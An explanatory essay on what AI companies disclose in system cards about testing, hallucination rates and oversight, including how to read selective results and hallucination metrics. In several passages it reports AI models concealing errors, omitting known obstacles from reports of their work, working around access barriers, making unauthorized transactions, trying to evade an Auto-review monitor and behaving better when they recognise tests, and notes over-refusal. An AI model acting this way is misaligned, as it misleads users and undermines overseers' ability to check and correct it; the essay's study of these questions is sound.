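# What AI companies should disclose about testing, hallucination rates and human oversight

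## The documents in which AI companies report their testing

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release and publish some of the results. The most important publication is the system card, which comes out with a new model and describes the company's tests, the risks it found and the protections it added. Short model cards, web pages of updated scores, risk reports and incident reports contain some of the same information, and launch posts repeat selected figures. The company that made the model writes almost all of these documents, and outside readers have to decide how much to trust them.

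Many of the figures concern hallucinations, false or unsupported statements that an AI system presents as fact. Others come from red-teaming, testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. Companies also describe human oversight, the arrangements that let people check, correct or stop an AI system.

Anthropic's 193-page *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) contains a typical disclosure. Anthropic asked the model questions on 41 topics without giving it web search or any other reference source. It counted each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention, meaning that the model said it did not know. Accuracy was 11% higher than for the preceding model, Opus 4.8, and the hallucination rate was 6% higher. Both could rise because Opus 5 abstained less often and got some of the additional questions right and others wrong.

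Someone deciding whether to rely on Opus 5 would need to know more about this result. The 6% could mean six more wrong answers per hundred questions, or a relative increase, such as from 20% to 21.2%. A chart beside the text shows the split, so a patient reader can work out which. Anthropic doesn't give the number of questions in the text. The reader would also want to know who or what judged the answers, whether the errors would disappear if the model could search the web, and whether anyone else would get the same result, since Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself. These gaps don't make the disclosure a bad one, because Anthropic put the unwelcome half of the finding in its executive summary when it could easily have left it out. But the percentages mean little to a reader who does not know how the test worked.

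### From model cards to system cards

The documents in which AI companies report their testing grew out of a much shorter one, the model card. Mitchell and colleagues, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), proposed that developers publish one with each trained model, stating its intended use and its test results. They wanted the card to give scores for different groups of people as well as an overall score, so that readers could see whether the model worked worse for some groups. They also hoped that potential users could compare models once cards were standard.

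*What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Cards have been less successful in their hoped-for role of helping people compare models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards and found 947 different section names. Information on usage alone appeared under 97 of them. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered technical matters such as the model's architecture, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

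Mamirov and colleagues then scored the documentation of 50 models for completeness. Hallucinations were worth 4 points per model, or 200 in all, and the documentation lost 124 of them. The scoring was rough, since three language models did it by majority vote. A full score means that a developer wrote about a subject in detail, not that what it wrote was true. Large developers did better than the rest and earned around 80% of all available points.

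Those developers now write far longer documents. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic call theirs system cards, where the system is the model plus the filters, instructions and tools around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages. Even a blogger who had read several such cards in a row admits, in the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, to skipping parts. A long card can still have little on the subject a reader cares about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about fifty pages on whether the model respects its limits and whether monitors can follow its reasoning, but only roughly one page on hallucinations.

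Cards also change after publication. Anthropic corrected the Fable and Mythos card two days after release because it had printed the wrong model's name on figures in three sections. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores after nineteen days because it had misconfigured the tests. Both companies list their corrections at the front of the card, which is good practice, but anyone who copied a figure on launch day may have one that the company has since corrected.

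Finding the right card takes some care, because OpenAI published four of these documents in eleven weeks. The Astra card came out on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on October 7 and covers an update to two related models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, covers another model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17.

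### Safety hubs, risk reports and incident reports

A system card mostly describes a model as it stood at launch. In May 2025, OpenAI opened its safety evaluations hub, a web page meant to keep such results current, with scores for hallucinations, harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and obedience to instructions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company's statement that the hub would let it share metrics on an ongoing basis. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* pointed out that OpenAI runs the tests and chooses which results to show, and OpenAI itself spoke of sharing "a subset". The company publishes its system cards in a separate, newer library called the Deployment Safety Hub.

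Risk reports cover a whole company. Anthropic's cover all of its models at the time of publication and explain how the models' capabilities, the ways they could contribute to a catastrophe and the company's countermeasures relate to one another. Anthropic publishes these reports on their own schedule, and each system card released between them discusses how one new model changes the overall assessment. A card can therefore depend on an argument in another document. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers readers to the August risk report for the background to its "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity testing. The public version of that report has redactions.

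Unlike a system card, which mainly covers planned tests, an incident report starts from something that went wrong. According to Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, OpenAI published six cases in September 2026 in which its models had concealed errors or invented data, along with rules for reporting later incidents. Such reports can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. They cannot give a failure rate, because they do not show how many times the models behaved properly.

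### Launch posts

Launch posts and advertisements are sales documents, and far more people probably see them than see system cards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes the line "A new standard for professional work", and one of its seven headings is about safety. A launch post may quote accurate figures from a company's tests, but the company chooses which figures to include and puts most of the test conditions in footnotes.

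The launch post for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, shows that a company's reported results can change within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. Early in the afternoon, it listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day they had returned to 4.2% and 12.2%. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That explanation is probably right, and it means that ordinary variation can be as large as the published hallucination rate itself.

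OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point page published the same day, does not mention hallucinations. Readers have to open the card to learn what the company tested. The card's one hallucination test uses ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and OpenAI warns that error rates on such material should be much higher than in everyday use. If the 4.2% comes from this test, it is not the share of ordinary answers that contain an error, which may well be lower. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items.

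Even the card's own summary can leave out caveats. The overview repeats the card's opening section almost word for word, but omits a sentence from the paragraph on Astra's good behaviour in tests. That sentence refers readers to the limits placed on those results by evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

### Benchmarks, graders and harnesses

An evaluation is a structured test with a rule for scoring the results. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, so that people can run the same test on many models. The grader is the person or model that decides whether a response passes.

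Scoring rules can change a result by several points. Long answers tend to score higher on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of medical questions from clinicians' work, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Both scores are correct, but anyone comparing Astra with a rival needs to use either adjusted or unadjusted scores for both models.

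The harness, the software and tools that connect a model to a test, can matter much more. Forlini reports that the foundation that created the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 measured Astra at 63% with the standard harness and at 99.9% with a particularly powerful one. OpenAI's launch post listed 99.99%. Harnesses have become more important as companies have begun to test models on long tasks with tools. Many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

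Another setting to look for is effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's launch post for Astra includes a disclaimer that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Customers may not be able to buy the effort level that produced a given score. OpenAI at one point raised a cybersecurity score for GPT-5.6 Sol from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level not on sale.

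### Testing a model and testing a product

A company can test the model alone, which is the trained network, or the whole product that customers use, and the results may differ widely. The product includes the model, the company's standing instructions, tools such as web search, and safeguards around the model, such as filters that block a request or monitoring that flags misuse.

OpenAI ran Astra's main jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, and notes that they measure one layer of protection. For simulated office work, it published results with and without a written policy on when the models should stop and get the user's approval. The policy is on by default for users. With it, the rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Publishing only the figures without the policy would make GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model,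 look much worse than it is by default, but omitting them would hide how much the results depend on a few instructions.

Outside testers have found the same difference. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compared versions of one model with different safeguards, using requests for help in evading biological screening. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused. Versions with full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Someone who had tested only the finished product would have seen it refuse every request throughout, and would not have known that the filters were responsible for nearly all the refusals.

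Adding safeguards can worsen some scores. When Anthropic's filters catch a risky request to Opus 5, they either end the conversation or pass the request to the older Opus 4.8, which behaves slightly worse on several of the company's measures. The full system therefore did worse than Opus 5 alone on a measure of willingness to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that the full system is still safer because the older model is less capable of giving useful help. That is plausible, but the score does not show whether it is true, because scores this low mostly reflect willingness to help rather than how much damage the help could do.

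The word "safeguards" can be ambiguous. Anthropic states near the start of the card that its evaluations "include safeguards" unless it specifies otherwise. Yet it ran its standard behavioural audit without the filters, then repeated it with them to measure the full system. In the opening statement, "safeguards" apparently covers the refusals that Anthropic trained into the model.

### Who reads these documents, and what they have to decide

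Consumers have to decide whether to act on an answer or check it first. The Opus 5 result helps them only a little, because it comes from a test without web search and isn't broken down by the kinds of questions they are likely to ask. A plain statement of where the product tends to go wrong would help them more than an overall rate.

A business buyer must decide whether to use a model in a particular service and how much staff checking to pay for. Mamirov and colleagues observe that hospitals, schools and public agencies often cannot see a model's risks, its test protocols or what changed between versions. Buyers who build their own product on a model also need to know which setup the company tested. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in Anthropic's own app, where the standing instructions include safety guidance, than through the developer interface with no such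 instructions. A buyer who uses that interface has to supply the missing guidance.

Journalists must decide whether to repeat a figure and how to qualify it, often early and from drafts. For example, the draft of the Astra post that OpenAI sent to news organisations before publication had 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, while the live post later had 99.99%. To check whether a result holds up, researchers need the test items, the harness and the settings, or enough detail to rebuild them.

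Regulators have to judge whether a company has met its legal duties and whether to step in, and a public system card contains only part of the information they need. Anthropic, for instance, explains how it meets California and European Union rules in a separate compliance framework, which its system card only cites.

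## When a company's disclosure is a reason to trust its product

Trust is an attitude in which someone relies on a product and accepts that it could fail. Trustworthiness is a property of the product or of the company that sells it. One often exists without the other. For example, a lawyer who files a brief without checking a chatbot's citations trusts the chatbot, whether or not the cases exist.

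The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*, that public debate pays too much attention to how much people trust. More trust in something unreliable does harm. People need to place trust well and refuse it well, and in later work O'Neill said this means judging whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable. In the lectures, she was also sceptical of transparency as a remedy, because publishing more information can overwhelm readers with material they can't assess and doesn't stop anyone from deceiving them.

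A reader of a system card has to judge both whether the AI model is competent and reliable at a task and whether the company describing it is honest. An honest company may sell an unreliable product and admit that it is unreliable.

Trust in a system is warranted when it matches how reliable the system is for the use in question. The same person may be right to let a model summarise emails but wrong to let it work out drug doses. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how people who trust a system too much use it where it fails, while those who trust it too little leave a useful system idle.

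Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that warranted trust must come from the system's trustworthiness. Someone who trusts a reliable model because they liked its advertisement is lucky, since the same advertisement would have persuaded them to trust an unreliable one.

A company's disclosure is informative to the extent that an unsafe product would have been unlikely to lead to it. ("Unsafe" here means that the product fails too often for the use someone has in mind.) If a safe product would have led to the same disclosure as an unsafe one, readers have no reason to change their minds, even if the disclosure is true. "We take safety seriously" is uninformative because any company can write it. A money-back guarantee is more informative because a company with a bad product would lose money on it. In a 2013 talk, O'Neill gave the example of a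 shop that takes back socks with no questions asked.

### What five passed tests are worth

Test results are more informative than slogans, but how much more depends on how the company chose them. Suppose a safe product passes any given safety test with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.6, and a reader initially thinks the product is equally likely to be either. The company names five tests in advance and runs them, and the product passes them all. A safe product would pass all five 77% of the time (0.95^5) and an unsafe one about 8% of the time (0.6^5). This result is about 10 times as likely if the product is safe, so the reader should now put the chance that it is safe at about 91%.

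Now suppose the company runs 20 tests, looks at the results and publishes five passes. An unsafe product passes 12 of the 20 on average and will have at least five passes 99.97% of the time. A safe product will practically always have five as well, so the reader learns almost nothing from seeing the same five passes as before.

| What the company publishes | Odds in favour of "safe" | Chance that it is safe, starting from 50% |
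|---|---|---|
| Five passes on five tests named in advance | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Four passes and one failure on those five tests | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
| Five passes picked from 20 tests | 1.0003 to 1 | 50% |
| All 20 results, with 19 passes | about 770 to 1 | 99.9% |
| All 20 results, with 12 passes | about 1 to 68,000 | almost 0% |

Safe products rarely fail in this example, so a single failure outweighs four passes, and omitting a failure is very misleading. A company needs only a few extra tests to mislead readers this way. If it runs six tests and publishes five passes, the odds fall from 10 to 1 to about 4 to 1. With eight tests they are 1.7 to 1, and with ten, 1.2 to 1. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the company ran can't tell which of these cases applies.

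Testimonials have the same problem. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey, who found the model a significant improvement on complex legal tasks. Grupen may well be right about Harvey's tests. But readers can't tell from the quotation alone how many early customers tried the model, and at least one of them would probably have liked even a mediocre model.

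OpenAI tested whether Astra would try to get around Auto-review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands, and Astra never did. Astra also never attacked the decoy targets that OpenAI had planted in a set of very hard hacking problems. But when it ran into ordinary barriers during its work, such as "access denied" errors, it looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published all three results in the Astra system card, but someone who quoted only the first two would give readers far too good an impression of the model.

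The calculation is generous because it treats the five tests as independent, when tests from one company often resemble one another. If all five have the same blind spot, passing them may be little more informative than passing one, which raises the reader's estimate that the product is safe from 50% to only 61%. The unsafe product's pass rate may also be higher than 0.6, because the company trained the model on similar tasks or because the model recognises tests and behaves better during them. At a pass rate of 0.8, five passes favour "safe" by only 2.4 to 1. OpenAI says that it built the Auto-review test after it had finished training Astra, which is a good reason to give that zero more weight.

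Companies can get some of the benefit of naming tests in advance by running the same ones on every model, because readers can then notice when a test disappears. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and explained that recent models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Readers can check that explanation against the scores in earlier cards. Without it, they couldn't have known whether OpenAI dropped the tests because they had become too easy or because the results were embarrassing.

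### When silence is bad news

Economists have argued since Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that selective disclosure should be self-defeating. Imagine four companies whose products have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Buyers know the four scores but not which company has which. If every company stays silent, buyers assume the average, 60, so the companies with 90 and 70 gain by publishing their scores. Buyers then know that a silent company has either 50 or 30 and assume 40, so the company with 50 publishes too. Only the company with 30 is still silent, so buyers can infer its score. Economists call this process unravelling, and it can happen without a disclosure law as long as buyers are sceptical.

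The argument rests on five premises, all of them doubtful in the AI market. If it worked for AI, a reader could assume that a company that doesn't publish its hallucination rate has a bad one.

**The company must know its score, and buyers must know that it does.** Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that unravelling stops when a silent firm might have no results to report, because firms with bad results can then pass for firms with none. Outsiders rarely know which tests an AI company has run. Some quantities, such as the share of everyday answers that contain an error, are hard even for the company to measure. A company that expects a bad result also has a reason not to run the test.

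**The company can stay silent but cannot mislead.** In the example, the company with a score of 30 cannot publish a 70. A large AI company would take a serious risk by inventing a figure, since many of its employees would know. But it can mislead without inventing one, because the choice of harness can change a score as much as it did for Astra. Independent audits could make this premise partly true.

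Buyers can infer less from a company's silence when disclosure could do harm. Publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers, and detailed test results can help competitors. Anthropic may have redacted parts of its August risk report for reasons like these. Because good companies sometimes have innocent reasons for silence, companies with something to hide can stay silent without looking as suspicious.

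**Everyone agrees which result is better** in the example because the four companies have scores on one scale. AI products have scores on many scales, and these can conflict. Anthropic's Opus 5, for example, became more accurate but also hallucinated more. OpenAI warns that some of the higher jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, one of its smaller models, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A company can publish only the scores on which it does well, and few readers will notice that others are missing.

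Buyers may not notice when a company withholds information, or may not draw the right conclusion from it. They would need to know what the company could have published, and most consumers never open a system card. Jin, Luca and Martin found in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) that even in a simple laboratory game, people were not suspicious enough when information was withheld.

Unravelling can be incomplete even in much easier conditions than these. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) studied salad dressings in American supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. Fat content is a single number that producers can measure cheaply and anyone can check. The low-fat dressings already had labels, but many of the fattier ones did not. When the law required labels on those too, the fattiest dressings lost market share. Apparently,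 many shoppers had not realised that a missing label suggested a high fat content.

If an AI company leaves a figure out of its documents, that alone is weak evidence that the figure is bad. There are fewer innocent explanations, and so the evidence is stronger, when outsiders know the company has the figure, for instance because it published the same measure for its last model, and when competitors publish theirs without apparent harm.

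### What OpenAI's admission about GPT-6.2 supports

Readers tend to be more willing to believe a company when it publishes bad news about its own product. Similarly, American federal courts normally exclude hearsay, but they make an exception for some "statements against interest", which were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them to be true.

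OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 contains a disclosure that looks like a reason to trust the product. According to one of the card's opening highlights, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. But both were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, a model might report that it had finished a piece of software without mentioning that it never got the software to run.

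OpenAI's sentence describes the new model hiding obstacles in general more often, not just coding failures. It gives no rate, so the increase could be from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. A reader who wants the size of the change has to go past the highlights to the detailed results. The finding probably comes from the section there called Blocker Deception, since a blocker is an obstacle that stops a task from going forward.

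OpenAI compares both new models with GPT-6 Astra, but the natural predecessor of GPT-6.2 Sol is GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model. Readers can't tell from the sentence whether Sol became worse than its own earlier version. GPT-6 Astra is also a demanding standard. In the September card's test of misleading reports about coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra, with both models at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-6.2 could therefore be clearly worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

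Readers also can't safely combine results from different cards into one trend. September's Coding Deception test counted false reports of completed actions, tool access, checks and continuing background work. In the October card, OpenAI lists Blocker Deception where Coding Deception had been. The two may be closely related, but the new name suggests that OpenAI changed what it measures. A test can also change without being renamed. When OpenAI updated its alignment tests in September, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of trying to get around Auto-review rose from 5% to 7.3%.

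The conditions of such tests also limit how much they show about everyday use. OpenAI chose the Coding Deception tasks because they were likely to elicit dishonesty, and it warned that the rates would not match those in ordinary use. It also left out the standard instructions its own products give the model to prevent this kind of deception. If OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 the same way, customers using those products should see fewer omissions than the test found.

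With those limits, the admission is good evidence that the problem is real. OpenAI had little reason to invent a regression in its new flagship model. Evaluation awareness is also less of a worry than it would be with a favourable result. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, but a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would make the omissions look rarer than they are. The admission is a fairly clear reason for someone who gives GPT-6.2 a long task to check the work itself and not rely on the model's summary. OpenAI wrote in September that a model that misrepresents its work interferes with people's ability to supervise it.

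By the test for disclosures, the admission counts slightly against the product's safety, because the company would have been less likely to make it if the model reported every obstacle.

The admission also doesn't show that the rest of the card is true. The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), where a man had confessed to a drug offence and implicated someone else. The court held that the exception for statements against interest covers only the parts that damage the speaker, because people who mix truth with falsehood can use the damaging truth to make the rest believable. The reassuring half of OpenAI's sentence, that the models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations, therefore needs its own support. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, so he reads similar scores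 as a sign of losing ground. That may be too pessimistic as a general rule, but greater evaluation awareness does make a good score less informative.

The admission may still be a reason to think better of OpenAI, but how good a reason depends on what a less candid company would have done. Suppose a candid company publishes a regression like this 90% of the time and an evasive one 30% of the time. The candid company is then three times as likely to publish. But if the evasive company expected outsiders to find the problem anyway, it might publish 80% of the time to avoid looking worse later, and the ratio would drop to about 1.1. Outsiders might have found this problem, since programmers would probably notice some of the omissions in their own work and the UK's AI Security Institute had also tested GPT-6.2 for misaligned behaviour. An admission about something only OpenAI could see, such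 as a failure during training, would be stronger evidence of candour.

A record of admitting problems is a better reason for trust than any single admission. In the opening summary of its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. At the start of the Astra card, it reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The highlights for GPT-6.2 list weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which OpenAI says led it to adjust when the models refuse high-risk requests. These examples don't prove that OpenAI reports every regression it finds. But readers now know that it measures these things and usually mentions them, so they would have good reason to ask why if a future card left one out.

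## What a hallucination rate measures

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations a tester counts, divided by the number of questions, claims or responses in a set. The same behaviour can produce very different percentages depending on what the tester counts as a hallucination and what they divide by.

Some hallucinations are false statements about the world, such as a wrong date of birth. Others are statements that a supplied document does not support, such as a sales figure that appears in a summary but not in the original report. Researchers often use the term "factuality" when they check statements against the world and "faithfulness" when they check them against a document.

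A response can pass a check for faithfulness to its source and fail a check for truth, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital leaflet gives the wrong dose of a drug. A summary that repeats the wrong dose is faithful to the leaflet but false. If the summary corrects the dose without saying so, it is true, but a strict grader would count the correction as a hallucination because the leaflet doesn't support it.

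### What the tester divides by

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of short factual questions run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings. A grader marks each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or abstained (a). A partially correct answer is accurate but not at the right level of detail, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8.

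Two hypothetical models take the same 1,000-question test and give no partially correct answers. Model A gets 900 right and 80 wrong, and abstains on 20. Model B gets 500 right and 150 wrong, and abstains on 350.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers over all questions | i / (c + p + i + a) | 8% | 15% |
| Wrong answers over questions attempted | i / (c + p + i) | 8.2% | 23.1% |
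| Wrong answers over questions not answered correctly (the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate) | i / (p + i + a) | 80% | 30% |
| AA-Omniscience index, from −100 to 100 | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | 82 | 35 |

Model A has a lower hallucination rate than model B if the tester divides wrong answers by all questions or by attempted ones. Under the AA-Omniscience formula, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, model A's rate is 80% and model B's is 30%. Model A lacked the right answer to 100 questions and answered 80 of them wrongly, while model B lacked it for 500 and answered 150 wrongly.

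The share of attempted answers that are wrong is the more useful measure for someone who will act on answers without checking them, and by that measure model A is clearly the safer choice on these questions. The AA-Omniscience rate matters more to someone whose questions will be much harder than the ones in the test. If both models answered only half the questions correctly, and on the rest gave a wrong answer instead of declining as often as before, model A would be wrong on 40% of all questions and model B on 15%. Those rates might not stay the same, and Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their reliability groupings apply to questions of different difficulty.

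The AA-Omniscience rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 300 of the questions it used to abstain on, and nothing else changes. It now has 800 right, 150 wrong and 50 abstentions. Its rate rises from 30% to 75%, although it gives the same wrong answers as before.

Partially correct answers count in the denominator but not the numerator, so they lower the rate just as abstentions do. If a more generous grader moved 20 of model A's 80 errors into the partially correct group, the model's rate would fall from 80% to 60%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, uses the same formula.

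A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are right. At the benchmark's launch in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the better hallucination rates, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Those two figures imply that about 22% of its replies were wrong, more than were right. A model that always abstained would have a perfect hallucination rate of 0%, so calling a product "hallucination-free" doesn't imply that it answers many questions correctly. Such a model would also have scored 0 on the index, enough for fourth place among the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that no real model came close to always abstaining. Even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

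Published hallucination rates often leave out the denominator. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter summary from an annual report, gives rates of 22% to 94% for 26 leading models "in a new accuracy benchmark". It doesn't name the benchmark or specify what the percentages are out of. If the benchmark used the AA-Omniscience formula, a model with a 94% rate could still answer most questions correctly, but a reader could easily think it was wrong nearly all the time.

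### Why models guess instead of abstaining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The four researchers, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, trace such errors to two stages of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with a task that seems easier, judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that any language model can serve as such a judge by accepting statements to which it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. The rate at which a model produces false statements must therefore be at least roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges them. Some facts, like birthdays, follow no pattern,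 so a model can't work out one that it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Companies then train the model further, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives this stage because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing, so a model that abstains when unsure will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

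"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target in the instructions for each question. For example, the instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because wrong answers lose points. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the target. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip) and 9 for 90%.

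The size of the penalty can decide which model wins. A cautious hypothetical model C might get 500 of the 1,000 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstain on the other 490. With a penalty of 1, as in the AA-Omniscience index, model A beats it by 82 to 49. With a penalty of 9, model C wins by 41 to 18. A penalty of 1 rewards a model for answering whenever it is more than 50% confident, a threshold that is fine for trivia questions but far too low for questions about drug doses.

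The argument that such scoring encourages guessing is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues prove only what the best strategy is under it. They do not measure how much of any real model's guessing it causes. Other parts of training may also encourage guessing. In one common method, people rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the main model is trained to produce responses that the second model rates highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. Changing how public benchmarks are scored would not remove that incentive.

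Benchmarks also left developers some choice. They all faced the same benchmarks in 2025, yet Jackson and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, compared with 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 to abstain more often and accepted the lower accuracy scores. Putting most of the blame on benchmarks is convenient for a company in that position, but that explanation could still be right.

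Some researchers doubt that better scoring could eliminate hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of them on all inputs, and concludes that if the proof is correct, the practical aim is to manage and disclose them. The proof is compatible with the argument about scoring because the two treat abstentions differently. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output as a hallucination, including an abstention, whereas Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements. The proof also doesn't show how often a model will fail on the questions people actually ask. Larger models can estimate fairly accurately how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which is some evidence that developers could train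 models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues admit that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. A person might reply "I think it was 1912, but check", which is more useful than either "1912" alone or a refusal. AA-Omniscience has no category for such a reply. Its graders record an abstention only when the model gives no answer, so they would mark the hedged reply as fully wrong if the year was 1913.

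Mainstream rankings have moved a little in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. In version 5 of its overall Intelligence Index, from October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5% of the weight to avoiding hallucinations on AA-Omniscience and 10% to accuracy on the same questions.

### From claims to whole responses

Tests like AA-Omniscience use questions with one short answer. Most people ask for longer responses, such as a biography or a report, which have more chances to contain an error. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false and the errors are independent, about 18% of responses with 20 claims will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^20), as will about 39% of responses with 50 claims.

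Errors tend to cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name, for example, may get a whole paragraph wrong. In 1,000 responses of 20 claims each, an error rate of 1% per claim means 200 false claims. If each affected response contained five of them, only 40 responses, or 4%, would have errors. With the same rate per claim but errors that occur independently, about 18% of responses would contain at least one.

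A company can also make its error rate look lower by reporting it per claim rather than per response. If 5% of its 20-claim responses contain at least one error and the errors are independent, it can truthfully advertise an error rate of about 0.26% per claim.

Neither figure distinguishes a misspelt name from an invented court case. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a "material" hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. A client would probably judge it similarly, but someone still has to decide which hallucinations are material.

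### Search, difficulty, graders and repeated questions

Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience without web search or other tools to measure what models can recall. People who use a chatbot with search would probably see fewer errors. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Google found search tools improved accuracy on its own FACTS benchmark, and calls for replication by researchers with no ties to an AI company. Kalai and colleagues expect the benefit to have limits because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful, and search may not help with calculation errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word. A model can also misreport the pages it has read, so a test of a product with search needs to check faithfulness to those pages as well as factuality.

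Harder questions raise most hallucination rates. If a tester dropped 500 questions that model A had answered correctly, the share of all questions it got wrong would double from 8% to 16%. Its AA-Omniscience rate would stay at 80%, because that formula ignores right answers. Something similar happened to real models in October, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and most scores on the index fell. The company said the drop came from the change in questions, not from worse models.

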